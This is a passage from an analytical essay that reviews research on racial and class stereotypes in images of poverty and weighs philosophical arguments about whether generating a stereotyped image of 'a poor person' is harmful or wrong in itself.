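The rows are not strictly comparable, because Gilens counted people, van Doorn counted images and Dixon counted families. Dixon's publisher also campaigns against the bias he was measuring. But the three results are close, and *The News Media and the Racialization of American Poverty* reports largely the same trends in more than 12,000 stories from four daily newspapers. According to the paper, public discussion of poverty ignored Black people for most of US history before the 1960s, when the media turned its attention to Black poverty. The racial stereotype of poverty that image models have learned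 is therefore fairly recent.

It is harder to show that the pictures caused the beliefs. In a 1991 survey, the typical American thought that half of the country's poor were Black. Gilens points out that personal experience can't explain this. In Idaho, Utah and four other states, only 1% of the poor were Black, but people there gave an average answer of 47%. But they could also have got the idea from politicians or films.

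Gilens also found that between 1985 and 1991 the public's estimate of the Black share of the poor rose from 39% to 50%, while the Black share of the poor people pictured in the magazines rose from 50% to 63%. Both fell between two other surveys, in 1982 and 1994. But in the months before those two surveys, the magazines' figures were 34% and 26%, close to the real share, and most people still said that more of the poor were Black than white. Recent pictures can't have been the main reason for that belief, though decades of earlier ones may have been. Gilens acknowledges that he lacked the data to show the effect directly.

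Among white Americans who thought that more than half of the poor were Black, 46% wanted to cut welfare spending, compared with 26% of those who thought the share was under a quarter. The link hardly changed when Gilens controlled for age, income, party and ideology. It is still a correlation, so experiments are needed to find out how pictures affect the people who see them.

### Faces and benefits

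Gilens describes one such experiment, in which Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder showed white viewers a television report about an unemployed person who was either white or Black. Of those who saw the white person, 71% then named unemployment as one of the country's three most important problems, compared with 53% of those who saw the Black person. This is a large difference for one news story, but the experiment measured how important viewers thought unemployment was, not who they thought was unemployed.

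*The Relationship Between Mental Representations of Welfare Recipients and Attitudes Toward Welfare* (Brown-Iannuzzi, Dotsch and colleagues, 2017) used reverse correlation to make composite faces of a person on welfare and a person not on welfare. The starting face was a blend of a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Image of ‘Typical’ Welfare Recipient Linked With Racial Stereotypes*, raters who did not know what the faces represented rated the welfare recipient's face as more African American, lazier, less competent and less human than the other face.

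The researchers then showed both faces to 229 new participants and told them the faces were blends of real people who had applied for benefits. The participants were less willing to give food stamps or cash to the person in the welfare-recipient image. A stereotyped face can therefore affect a decision about money, which would matter to a real applicant who resembled it.

The welfare recipient's face in this experiment also looked less happy, less attractive and less likeable, so race may not have been the only cause of the difference. Participants were judging the people in the pictures, so the result does not show that seeing such a face reduces support for benefits in general. Every participant also saw both faces, so the experiment does not show what people would have decided without seeing either.

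An earlier experiment by the political scientist Franklin Gilliam, described in his Nieman Reports article *The 'Welfare Queen' Experiment*, included a group that saw no picture. At a Los Angeles shopping mall, Gilliam showed people an 11-minute newscast containing an invented report about Rhonda Germaine, a mother worried about new welfare laws. Some viewers saw a photograph of a white woman twice during the report, for about five seconds each time. Others saw a photograph of a Black woman instead, and a third group watched the report without a picture of Rhonda. A fourth group saw no report about welfare. Gilliam gives the results for white viewers.

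People who saw a picture of Rhonda, whatever her race, opposed welfare spending less than people who saw no picture. This supports the view of some photographers and charities that pictures of poor people help the poor. But the pictures also increased agreement with negative statements about Black people, by 10% on average. Compared with the white Rhonda, the Black Rhonda increased opposition to welfare spending by 5% and the tendency to blame individual failings by 10%.

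Hostility to Black people was highest among viewers who saw the white Rhonda, although Gilliam had expected the Black Rhonda to have the largest effect here as well. Those who saw the white Rhonda agreed with the negative statements 12% more than those who saw the Black Rhonda, and 23% more than those who saw no picture. If this result is right, replacing dark faces with pale ones could make racial attitudes worse. That would give some support to Bianchi and colleagues' literal claim that no choice of face makes the picture acceptable.

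This result is too uncertain to rely on. Gilliam made many comparisons, and one part of the study had only 136 people, so a surprising result could easily be due to chance. His explanation, that some white viewers blamed Black people for the difficulties of poor white people, is speculative. His viewers also saw one woman in a story about a contested policy, which is very different from seeing a varied set of faces.

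Later experiments have had conflicting results even on the simpler question of whether people are less generous when the recipients belong to a minority. *Framing social policy preferences*, a 2026 review, found that 23.5% of the relevant studies supported this idea, 36.5% clearly refuted it and 40% had mixed results. This count gives small studies as much weight as large ones, but it still makes it hard to say that showing a dark-skinned person in a picture of poverty reliably reduces support for the poor.

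Research by Erin Cooley and Jazmin Brown-Iannuzzi gives more reason for hope about pictures that include poor white people. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology reports that they found white Americans who think of white people as poor are more likely to believe that welfare recipients work hard, and to support welfare. But this is a correlation, and people who already sympathise with the poor may know more about who is poor.

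### Words, pictures and essences

A picture could do harm without making anyone less generous, by encouraging the essentialist belief that members of a group share an inner nature. In *Biological Conceptions of Race and the Motivation to Cross Racial Boundaries*, Williams and Eberhardt (2008) found that people who thought of race as biological accepted racial inequality more readily and were less interested in getting to know people of other races. In some of their studies, they created this difference in belief by giving people an article that presented race as either biological or socially constructed. They did not test whether pictures can also change how people think about race.

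Rhodes, Leslie and Tworek (2012), in *Cultural Transmission of Social Essentialism*, showed four-year-olds and adults a picture book about Zarpies, invented people who varied in race, sex and age. Some participants heard general sentences, such as "Zarpies are scared of ladybugs". Others heard the same facts about individuals, such as "This Zarpie is scared of ladybugs". The general sentences made both children and adults more likely to believe that Zarpies share an inborn nature. When the researchers led parents to believe this, the parents used more general sentences when talking to their children about Zarpies.

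All the participants saw the same pictures, so the wording must have caused the difference. This is a reason for caution in applying the result to image generators. A photograph of one person and the prompt "a poor person" are both more like "this Zarpie" than "Zarpies". The Zarpies were also a varied set of people under a single label, which is what a well-designed model might return for poverty. Such a set encouraged essentialism less when the sentences described individuals than when they described Zarpies in general.

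A hundred nearly identical faces, or one face under a heading such as "the face of poverty", might have the same effect as a general sentence, but Rhodes and colleagues did not test this.

Pictures can also convey a stereotype more strongly than words. In *Online Images Amplify Gender Bias*, Guilbeault and colleagues (2024) compared more than a million online images with billions of words for 3,495 social categories, such as "nurse" and "banker", and found stronger gender bias in the images. In an experiment with a nationally representative sample of Americans, people who searched Google for images of occupations afterwards held more biased beliefs about gender than people who searched for written descriptions.

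A likely reason is that text can leave out a person's sex or skin colour, while most photographs reveal both. The experiment shows that a search engine's skewed images are worse than text that leaves such details out, but not that a balanced set of images would be worse too.

### Experiments with generated faces

AlDahoul and colleagues come closest to comparing the effects of seeing balanced pictures and seeing none. In each of four experiments, Americans looked at six generated faces, answered a few questions about each and then estimated a percentage. Some saw a skewed set from Stable Diffusion XL, and others saw a more varied set from a version the researchers had adjusted. Another 135 people answered each question without seeing any faces.

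The four questions were about the share of white people in jobs such as chef and journalist, the share of men in jobs such as accountant and tailor, the share of Middle Eastern men with beards, and the share of Middle Eastern women with head coverings. On all four, people who had seen the varied faces gave less stereotyped answers than people who had seen no faces. The skewed faces made answers more stereotyped on every question except the one about white workers. The researchers chose sample sizes to detect a difference of about half a standard deviation. Labelling the pictures as AI-generated rather than as an artist's work made no significant difference.

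These results suggest that pictures of a social category don't always do harm, because people who saw the varied sets gave less stereotyped answers than people who saw no pictures. However, participants gave their estimates immediately after seeing the faces, so they may have treated the six pictures as a small sample or guessed what the researchers wanted. The questions about each face would also have drawn their attention to race, sex or beards. And a less stereotyped answer is not always more accurate, particularly for countries where most women cover their hair.

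*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment in which one group of participants saw 100 images of financial managers made with Stable Diffusion, 85% of them white men, and another group saw 100 abstract patterns. Participants judged which of six real people of different races and sexes was most likely to be a financial manager. Those who had seen the generated managers became more likely to choose the white man. No group saw a balanced set of managers.

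Seeing generated faces can also affect how people judge strangers who aren't in the pictures. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) asked 570 Americans to evaluate candidates for a customer service job. Depending on their group, participants saw some candidates with ordinary photographs, retouched photographs or generated faces. Among these candidates, every group also saw the same 12 test candidates, who had real photographs. People who had seen generated faces recommended 72.5% of the test candidates for an interview, while those who had seen ordinary photographs recommended 77.4%. They also rated the test candidates about 0.15 points lower on hireability and 0.17 points lower on trustworthiness.

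The effects are small, and Alvero and colleagues chose unusually attractive generated faces, so ordinary ones might have less effect. The generated faces also differed from the real photographs in polish and demographic make-up, so it isn't certain that beauty was the cause. The experiment still partly answers the objection that a generated face belongs to nobody and so can't hurt anyone, because the people who lost interviews were real people whose photographs were shown later.

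Something similar could happen with poverty, although Alvero and colleagues did not test it. A benefits officer who has seen many generated images of poor people with hollow cheeks and filthy collars might find a tidy, cheerful applicant less convincing. The applicant would then suffer for not looking like the pictures, whatever her race.

### A varied set of poor faces or none

None of these experiments compares a varied set of "poor" faces with no faces. AlDahoul and colleagues made that kind of comparison, but for occupations and Middle Eastern people. Gilliam compared a picture of a woman on welfare with no picture, but each viewer saw only one woman.

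The occupation results give some reason to expect that a varied set of images would improve people's beliefs about who is poor. Americans who think half of the country's poor are Black might lower their estimate after seeing a hundred faces in realistic proportions. Showing them nothing would probably not change it. Lei and Bodenhausen's composites suggest that people have a mental image of a poor person even when they are shown no picture, and that image may be worse than one a careful developer would provide.

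But if the faces in a varied set all looked tired and dirty, viewers might also learn that a poor person is easy to recognise. AlDahoul and colleagues' questions about percentages would not detect this effect, but researchers could test for it by asking viewers afterwards to sort photographs of real people into rich and poor and say how sure they were. Viewers who had become more confident without becoming more accurate would have learned something false from the pictures.

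A good experiment would also show some people the same faces without the word "poor". In the Zarpie study, the words changed beliefs while the pictures stayed the same, and the label could matter here too. If the faces encouraged people to judge wealth by looks only when labelled, the harm would come from presenting them as the faces of poor people, which is close to what Bianchi and colleagues object to. If a varied, labelled set made people's beliefs more accurate without making them more confident that they could judge wealth from a face, the request's effects on viewers would be harmless.

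## Whether an image can be wrong apart from its effects

Suppose a programmer tests a text-to-image model with a script that requests "the face of a poor person", checks that a file has arrived and deletes it before anyone sees the picture. If Bianchi and colleagues are right that such a request is harmful "in and of itself", something bad happened during the test, although no viewer learned a stereotype and no poor person was made worse off.

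In their next sentence they call the request "problematic in and of itself". This is a weaker claim than calling it harmful, because harm usually leaves someone worse off, while a problematic act might be rude, unfair or merely unwise.

People also call drink-driving wrong in itself, meaning that it is wrong even when the driver gets home safely, but it is wrong because drunk drivers tend to hurt people. A rule against asking for "a poor person" could also rest on risk, and would then depend on what such pictures usually do to viewers. That rule would give no reason to worry about the overnight script, which carries no such risk.

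The phrase could mean three other things. The image might set back somebody's interests simply by existing. It might express something demeaning, no matter who sees it. Or the person who makes it might be taking part in an unjust practice, like someone who buys a ticket to a segregated theatre.

### Setting back someone's interests

In *Harm to Others* (1984), the American philosopher of law Joel Feinberg gave the best-known definition of harm, which is that one person harms another by wrongfully setting back her interests. Her interests are the things she has a stake in, such as her health, savings or reputation. The victim need not notice the harm. If a man's lies turn a woman's neighbours against her, he has harmed her even if she never learns that he lied.

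But the lies harm her only if the neighbours hear them. If he had written them in a letter and burned it, her good name would be intact. The deleted picture is like the burned letter, so on Feinberg's definition it harms nobody. A novelist who generates a face to keep beside her while she writes about a poor character is in a slightly different position, because she sees the picture. If its hollow cheeks lead her to write every poor character as a wretch, her readers may come to think less of poor people, but that harm would come through the novel.

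AI researchers often use the broader idea of representational harm, and they disagree about where it occurs. Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, studied systems that attach written tags to photographs. They say the harm is to a group's standing in society and affects every member of the group. They describe four types: stereotyping, demeaning, erasing and reifying. To reify a group is to treat it as natural and fixed. In their view, a system that tags people as men or women by their looks does this, because it reinforces the belief that gender can be read from appearance. A model that returns a face for "a poor person" could similarly reinforce the belief that poverty can be seen in someone's appearance.

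This is close to what Bianchi and colleagues seem to have in mind, and it doesn't require the person in the picture to exist. But Katzman and colleagues explain the harm through outputs' effect on what people believe about a group, which in turn affects the group's standing, and a deleted picture can't change anyone's beliefs. They also complain that many tests for bias treat certain tags or pairings as self-evidently wrong and rarely connect them to a concrete harm.

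Katzman and colleagues also note that preventing one of these harms can cause another. Developers can avoid reifying a group by not naming it, but that can erase the group. They think the right choice depends on how the system will be used. Developers of a tagging system for a social media site might remove a tag that developers of a system for blind people would keep. Because developers should sometimes risk reifying a group to help blind users, that harm is a poor model for how a request could be wrong whatever its purpose.

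*Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms* (Chien and Danks, 2024) defines representational harm as a change in someone's thoughts or feelings that may lead to harm, and treats hostile behaviour only as evidence of such changes. In the paper's example, a program rates a loan applicant as a credit risk, but she gets the loan anyway. The rating may still harm her if it wrongly leads her to think less of herself. Similarly, a boy whose family relies on a food bank might feel ashamed when he sees a filthy, hopeless face captioned "a poor person", even if his classmates treat him no differently.

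This widens the range of effects that count as harm, but they are still effects. Chien and Danks also deny that associating a group with something bad is always a problem. They argue that it may be permissible to describe less-educated people as less creditworthy if this is true of the economy, and that the information could help governments design better policies.

*An Empirical Study of Metrics to Measure Representational Harms* (2023), which concerns language models, defines representational harm as a systematic association, within the model, between marginalised groups and negative perceptions or stereotypes. By that definition, which requires no viewer, a model that links dark skin with poverty contains the harm before anyone types a prompt. On this view, the request is irrelevant, because the programmer's script adds nothing to an association the model already had, and a model without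 the association could answer the same request harmlessly. Researchers can use the definition to test a model without recruiting viewers, but it does not explain who is worse off.

### Outputs as speech acts

*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to defending the claim that generating a picture is harmful in itself. It builds on the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea that people do things by speaking. Someone who asks "Can you pass the salt?" utters words, makes a request by uttering them, and usually gets the salt as a result. The paper applies these distinctions to the outputs of language models. A model that writes "Gay men are not very masculine" performs an act of stereotyping, which has consequences.

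They consider one of these consequences immediate. They think that a harmful social hierarchy, such as one of race or class, becomes more entrenched as soon as a model produces something that reflects it. Changes in people's beliefs and feelings may come then or later. If this is right, the overnight script did harm when it generated the images, even though it later deleted them.

It is hard to see how generating an image could be harmful in itself if nobody sees it. An unseen picture adds nothing to the pictures that shape how people rank one another, just as a new banknote that never leaves the printing works adds nothing to the money in circulation. The claim is more plausible in ordinary use, where the user sees the image almost as soon as the model produces it. Corvi and colleagues limit their account to language and say that it would need some adaptation to cover other kinds of output.

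Corvi and colleagues' distinction between an act and its consequences is more useful than their claim about timing. Someone who hears "Can you pass the salt?" has received a request even if she ignores it. They understand reifying the same way, as something a stereotyping output does regardless of how people react. A picture might likewise present poverty as visible even if no viewer comes to believe that it is.

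Whether a picture stereotypes a group depends on how someone uses it. By their definition, an output stereotypes a group if it portrays the members as alike and as different from other people, and treats the feature they share as a mark of true membership. A single face offered as one poor person does none of this, though a hundred matching faces come much closer to doing so.

### Demeaning people who never see the picture

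In *Equal Protection in the Key of Respect*, Hellman (2014) argues that an act can wrong people because of what it expresses, regardless of how they feel about it. In apartheid South Africa, the prison on Robben Island made Nelson Mandela and other Black prisoners wear short trousers, while white, Indian and mixed-race prisoners could wear long ones. Shorts were for boys, so the rule expressed the view that Black men had the status of children. Hellman thinks the rule wronged Mandela even though he kept his dignity and was not humiliated.

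On her account, an act wrongfully discriminates if it expresses denigration and the person or institution behind it has power over the people it affects. This could explain how a picture might wrong poor people who never look at it. Suppose a benefits office puts a generated face with rotten teeth and a vacant stare on its waiting-room door, above the words "Claimants this way". The picture demeans the claimants even if none of them sees it, and the office has a great deal of power over them.

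But the office could have used the same prompt and chosen a friendly, tidy face, so the wrong is in this picture and how the office used it. The novelist's sketch meets neither of Hellman's conditions. The novelist has no power over poor people, and giving one poor character a face expresses nothing about the others. Hellman's account doesn't fit the overnight script either. Shorts insulted Mandela because South Africans knew what they meant, but nobody was there to give the deleted file a meaning.

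A defender might say that the request is demeaning even if the picture isn't, because the words "the face of a poor person" imply that poor people have a certain kind of face. The words can imply this. A landlord who tells his agent to turn away anyone with the face of a poor person insults poor people even if none apply. But a user who asks for a picture in the same words may only want a portrait of someone who is poor.

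### Who is speaking when a model answers

An insult normally has a speaker. When a model responds to a prompt, the speaker could be the user, the model or the developer, and Corvi and colleagues do not settle which. Bianchi and colleagues often write as though the speaker were the model, saying that it "defines" attractiveness and "exoticizes" people with darker skin.

Someone who types "a poor person" and gets a dark-skinned man in rags did not choose the face, so she did not mean to say anything about dark-skinned men. Bianchi and colleagues describe such users as spreading stereotypes unintentionally. But if she sees the result and prints it in a leaflet, she is using the picture to say something, like an editor who picks a photograph from an agency's catalogue.

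Stable Diffusion probably didn't mean anything by the face either, but the face could still be an insult, because an act can have a meaning that nobody intended. Hellman gives the example of a mother who humiliates her teenage daughter by dancing awkwardly in front of her friends. Similarly, the meaning of a prison dress code doesn't depend on what the official who drafted it was thinking, and a company's product could also carry a message that nobody at the company intended.

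The developer is the best candidate to hold responsible for a pattern, though not for every picture. It chooses the training data, can inspect thousands of outputs and can retrain the model. *T-HITL Effectively Addresses Problematic Associations in Image Generation* (Epstein, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes such an effort at Meta. Given the prompt "A woman with a hippopotamus", an early research version of Meta's image model had produced a hippopotamus with human features, echoing an old insult about women's bodies. The prompt was innocent, and presumably nobody at Meta had wanted to insult women. But if a company knew about such results and did nothing, women could reasonably take its inaction as disrespect.

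### Whether stereotyping is always wrong

If all stereotyping were wrong, showing that every picture of "a poor person" stereotypes the poor would be enough to show that every such picture is wrong, whatever its effects. *Stereotypes And Stereotyping* (Blum, 2004) argues that every stereotype is bad in some way. Blum defines stereotypes as false or misleading generalisations that people hold on to despite contrary evidence. People who hold a stereotype keep the group at a moral distance, fail to see its members as individuals and overlook the differences among them. This is true even of flattering stereotypes, such as the belief that Asian people are good at maths, though Blum considers these less objectionable, other things being equal.

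A modest statistical difference doesn't make a stereotype true either. By Blum's reasoning, "Poor people have bad teeth" implies that at least a large majority of them do.

But Blum describes faults in how people think, and a user can look at one generated face without concluding anything about poor people in general. The novelist may even be correcting these faults, because she is inventing a particular person with a name, a temper and a past.

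Erin Beeghly's *What's Wrong with Stereotyping?* (2025) defines stereotyping more broadly, as any judgement of a person by group membership, and argues that it is not always wrong. Her example of a harmless generalisation is that queer people are fabulous. When stereotyping is wrong, she thinks several wrongs tend to occur together. According to Puddifoot's *Book Review* (2026), Beeghly considers prejudice, harm, disrespect, inequality and loss of freedom, among others, and concludes that none of them explains every case of wrongful stereotyping.

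One advantage of the broader definition is that people can't escape criticism by insisting that their generalisation is true. Beeghly discusses *Nguyen v. INS*, a 2001 US Supreme Court case about the different treatment of mothers and fathers. Justice Kennedy argued that mothers plainly have a better chance of developing a loving relationship with their children, and wrote, "This is not a stereotype." The four dissenting justices strongly objected to his analysis.

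Beeghly also examines the complaint that stereotyping fails to treat people as individuals. She begins with a photograph of Barbara Gittings, an American gay rights activist of the 1960s, whose sign demanded that homosexuals "be judged as individuals". The most natural interpretations of the sign seem to imply that it is wrong even to notice somebody's sex or race from their looks, which is absurd. In an earlier article, *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals* (2018), she calls the complaint "disarmingly slippery". The complaint is especially hard to apply to a generated face, because there is no individual whom the user has failed to consider.

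Puddifoot objects that a list of possible wrongs gives people no way to settle disagreements about particular cases. Pictures of poverty raise this problem, since one viewer may see dignity in a child's patched coat where another sees an insult. But if Beeghly is even roughly right, no single wrong is present in all stereotyping, so it would be surprising to find one in every picture of a poor person.

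### Taking part in an unjust practice

It can be wrong to buy a ticket to a segregated theatre even if the theatre would sell every seat anyway. In *Discrimination and Subordination*, Moreau examines the idea that discrimination is wrong because it unjustly subordinates some people to others, creating or maintaining superior and inferior classes when everyone ought to have equal status. Someone who believes an image can be wrong apart from its effects could argue that mass-producing poor people's faces is a practice of this kind, since anyone can order such a face in seconds, in any style, while poor people have no say in how they appear. On this view, each request takes part in the practice. In discussing pictures of occupations, Bianchi and colleagues mention a related duty not to make existing injustices worse, citing other work by Hellman.

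This is the most promising objection to the overnight script, because people can take part in a practice without an audience. The programmer used the tool and perhaps paid for it.

One reply is that a practice can do harm even if no single act within it is wrong. Arneson (2006), in *What Is Wrongful Discrimination?*, considers people who have mild racial preferences about where they live. Their choices may together cause great social harm, but he argues that none need be wrong unless morality is only about consequences. Many readers will reject this example because they think it is wrong to avoid neighbours of another race, however small the effect. Their objection is to the motive, which the programmer does not share.

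A practice also has to be unjust for some reason. Segregated theatres were unjust because they marked Black people as inferior and kept them out of the good seats. If generating pictures of poor people is unjust because the pictures spread stereotypes or insult the poor, the objection again depends on effects or meanings. Someone who typed the same prompt into a model that returned respectful pictures of varied people would not take part in that injustice.

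### Pictures made to expose a stereotype

Suppose a teacher types "a poor person" in front of her class, gets six dark-skinned men in rags and asks the pupils what is wrong with the results. Her prompt and pictures are the same as anyone else's. If the request were wrong in itself, it would be wrong here too, yet most people would consider this a good lesson, provided she took care not to embarrass pupils who are poor.

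Defenders can reply that an act may be wrong in itself but justified, like a lie that protects a refugee. Bianchi and colleagues need such a reply, because they generated 100 faces of "a poor person" for their own study. They do explain their decision to print striking examples, citing research suggesting that such examples often move people to act against a danger more than statistics do, and saying that they wanted to counterbalance the attractive pictures that image-generation websites select for display.

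The researchers begin their paper by warning that the images may upset readers, and they offer the full set to other researchers on request. The warning makes sense if the harm comes from seeing the images. If generating them were itself harmful, the researchers would also have had a reason to generate as few as possible, but they don't discuss this. They could say that they needed the other 90 faces to show that the ten they printed were not a fluke.

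Epstein and colleagues generated offensive pictures while retraining Meta's model to produce fewer of them. They used a research model with no built-in safeguards to produce pictures of people alongside animals or objects that feature in insults, expecting some to be offensive. Human reviewers selected the pictures that were inoffensive and of good quality, and the team trained Meta's model on those. If making an offensive picture is wrong in itself, the team did wrong repeatedly. It seems more natural to say there was nothing wrong with making the rejected pictures.

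Composite portraits are harder to defend, because they create a new typical face. For *The Latent Gaze*, Ding, of Duke University, had Stable Diffusion XL generate thousands of portraits for each of several social labels, such as "an immigrant". Each pixel in a label's composite is the median of that pixel across all the label's portraits. Ding calls the result "a portrait of the label itself", which suggests that it depicts the model's associations rather than immigrants. *GLEaN*, for which Ding ran a survey, uses the same method.

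The method nevertheless produces the kind of picture that Blum's account gives reason to distrust. A composite hides most of the variety in the pictures it combines, so even a thousand pictures of very different immigrants would yield one face. A composite can show which way a model's pictures skew, but not how alike they are.

The *GLEaN* survey tested whether people needed to see the faces to notice the patterns. Its 291 American participants saw either 40 composite portraits with captions or a table giving the gender and skin tone of the faces used to make them. Both groups noticed that the people in criminal and vulnerable roles had darker skin, and they reported understanding the patterns about equally well. Participants took an average of 56 seconds to take in the portraits, compared with 83 for the table. Republicans who saw the portraits were more concerned about the patterns than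 Republicans who saw the table, but this was one of only two significant results among 114 tests for such differences between groups.

The researchers could have made most of their point without generating a face for "a welfare recipient". They asked participants about their attitudes to AI, not to people on welfare, so the results do not show whether the portraits did any harm.

The participants knew what they were looking at, because each portrait carried its prompt and the instructions explained how the researchers had made it. Presented this way, the composite accurately shows the typical look of the images the model returned. It would be false to present it as the typical look of people on welfare.

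Labels do less to correct pictures that are insulting by themselves. Blum distinguishes stereotypes from demeaning images such as old American film caricatures of Asians with buck teeth, which he compares to ethnic slurs. A museum can label such a caricature as racist, but the image still makes fun of Asians. With an ordinary portrait of a dark-skinned man, any insult comes from pairing it with the word "poor", so an honest caption can correct it, but only while the caption stays attached.

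### Wrongs that harm nobody

A sceptic can accept all this and still say that the programmer's script wronged nobody. No one saw the picture, no one's interests suffered, and the person in it does not exist. The usual reply is that an act can be wrong without being harmful. For example, a nurse who reads a stranger's medical file out of curiosity and tells nobody has wronged the patient, even if the patient never suffers. Beeghly, in *Disrespect, Harm, and Wrongful Stereotyping*, defends a theory in which either disrespect or harm is enough to make stereotyping wrong.

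The example of the nurse shows that an act can be wrong without causing harm. But by replacing "harmful" with "wrong", the reply gives up the stronger of the two words that Bianchi and colleagues used. The example also does little to show that the deleted picture was wrong, because the nurse's patient is a real person with a right to privacy. Someone defending the reply would have to say which right of poor people the script violated. It can't be a right not to have their appearance imagined, since that would rule out illustrated novels about poverty.

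A right not to be an object of contempt is more plausible. Many people would think a man was doing something wrong if he generated pictures of grovelling beggars to amuse himself and then deleted them, even if he never treated a poor person badly. But they would be objecting to his contempt, and the programmer, the novelist and the teacher can type "a poor person" without feeling any.
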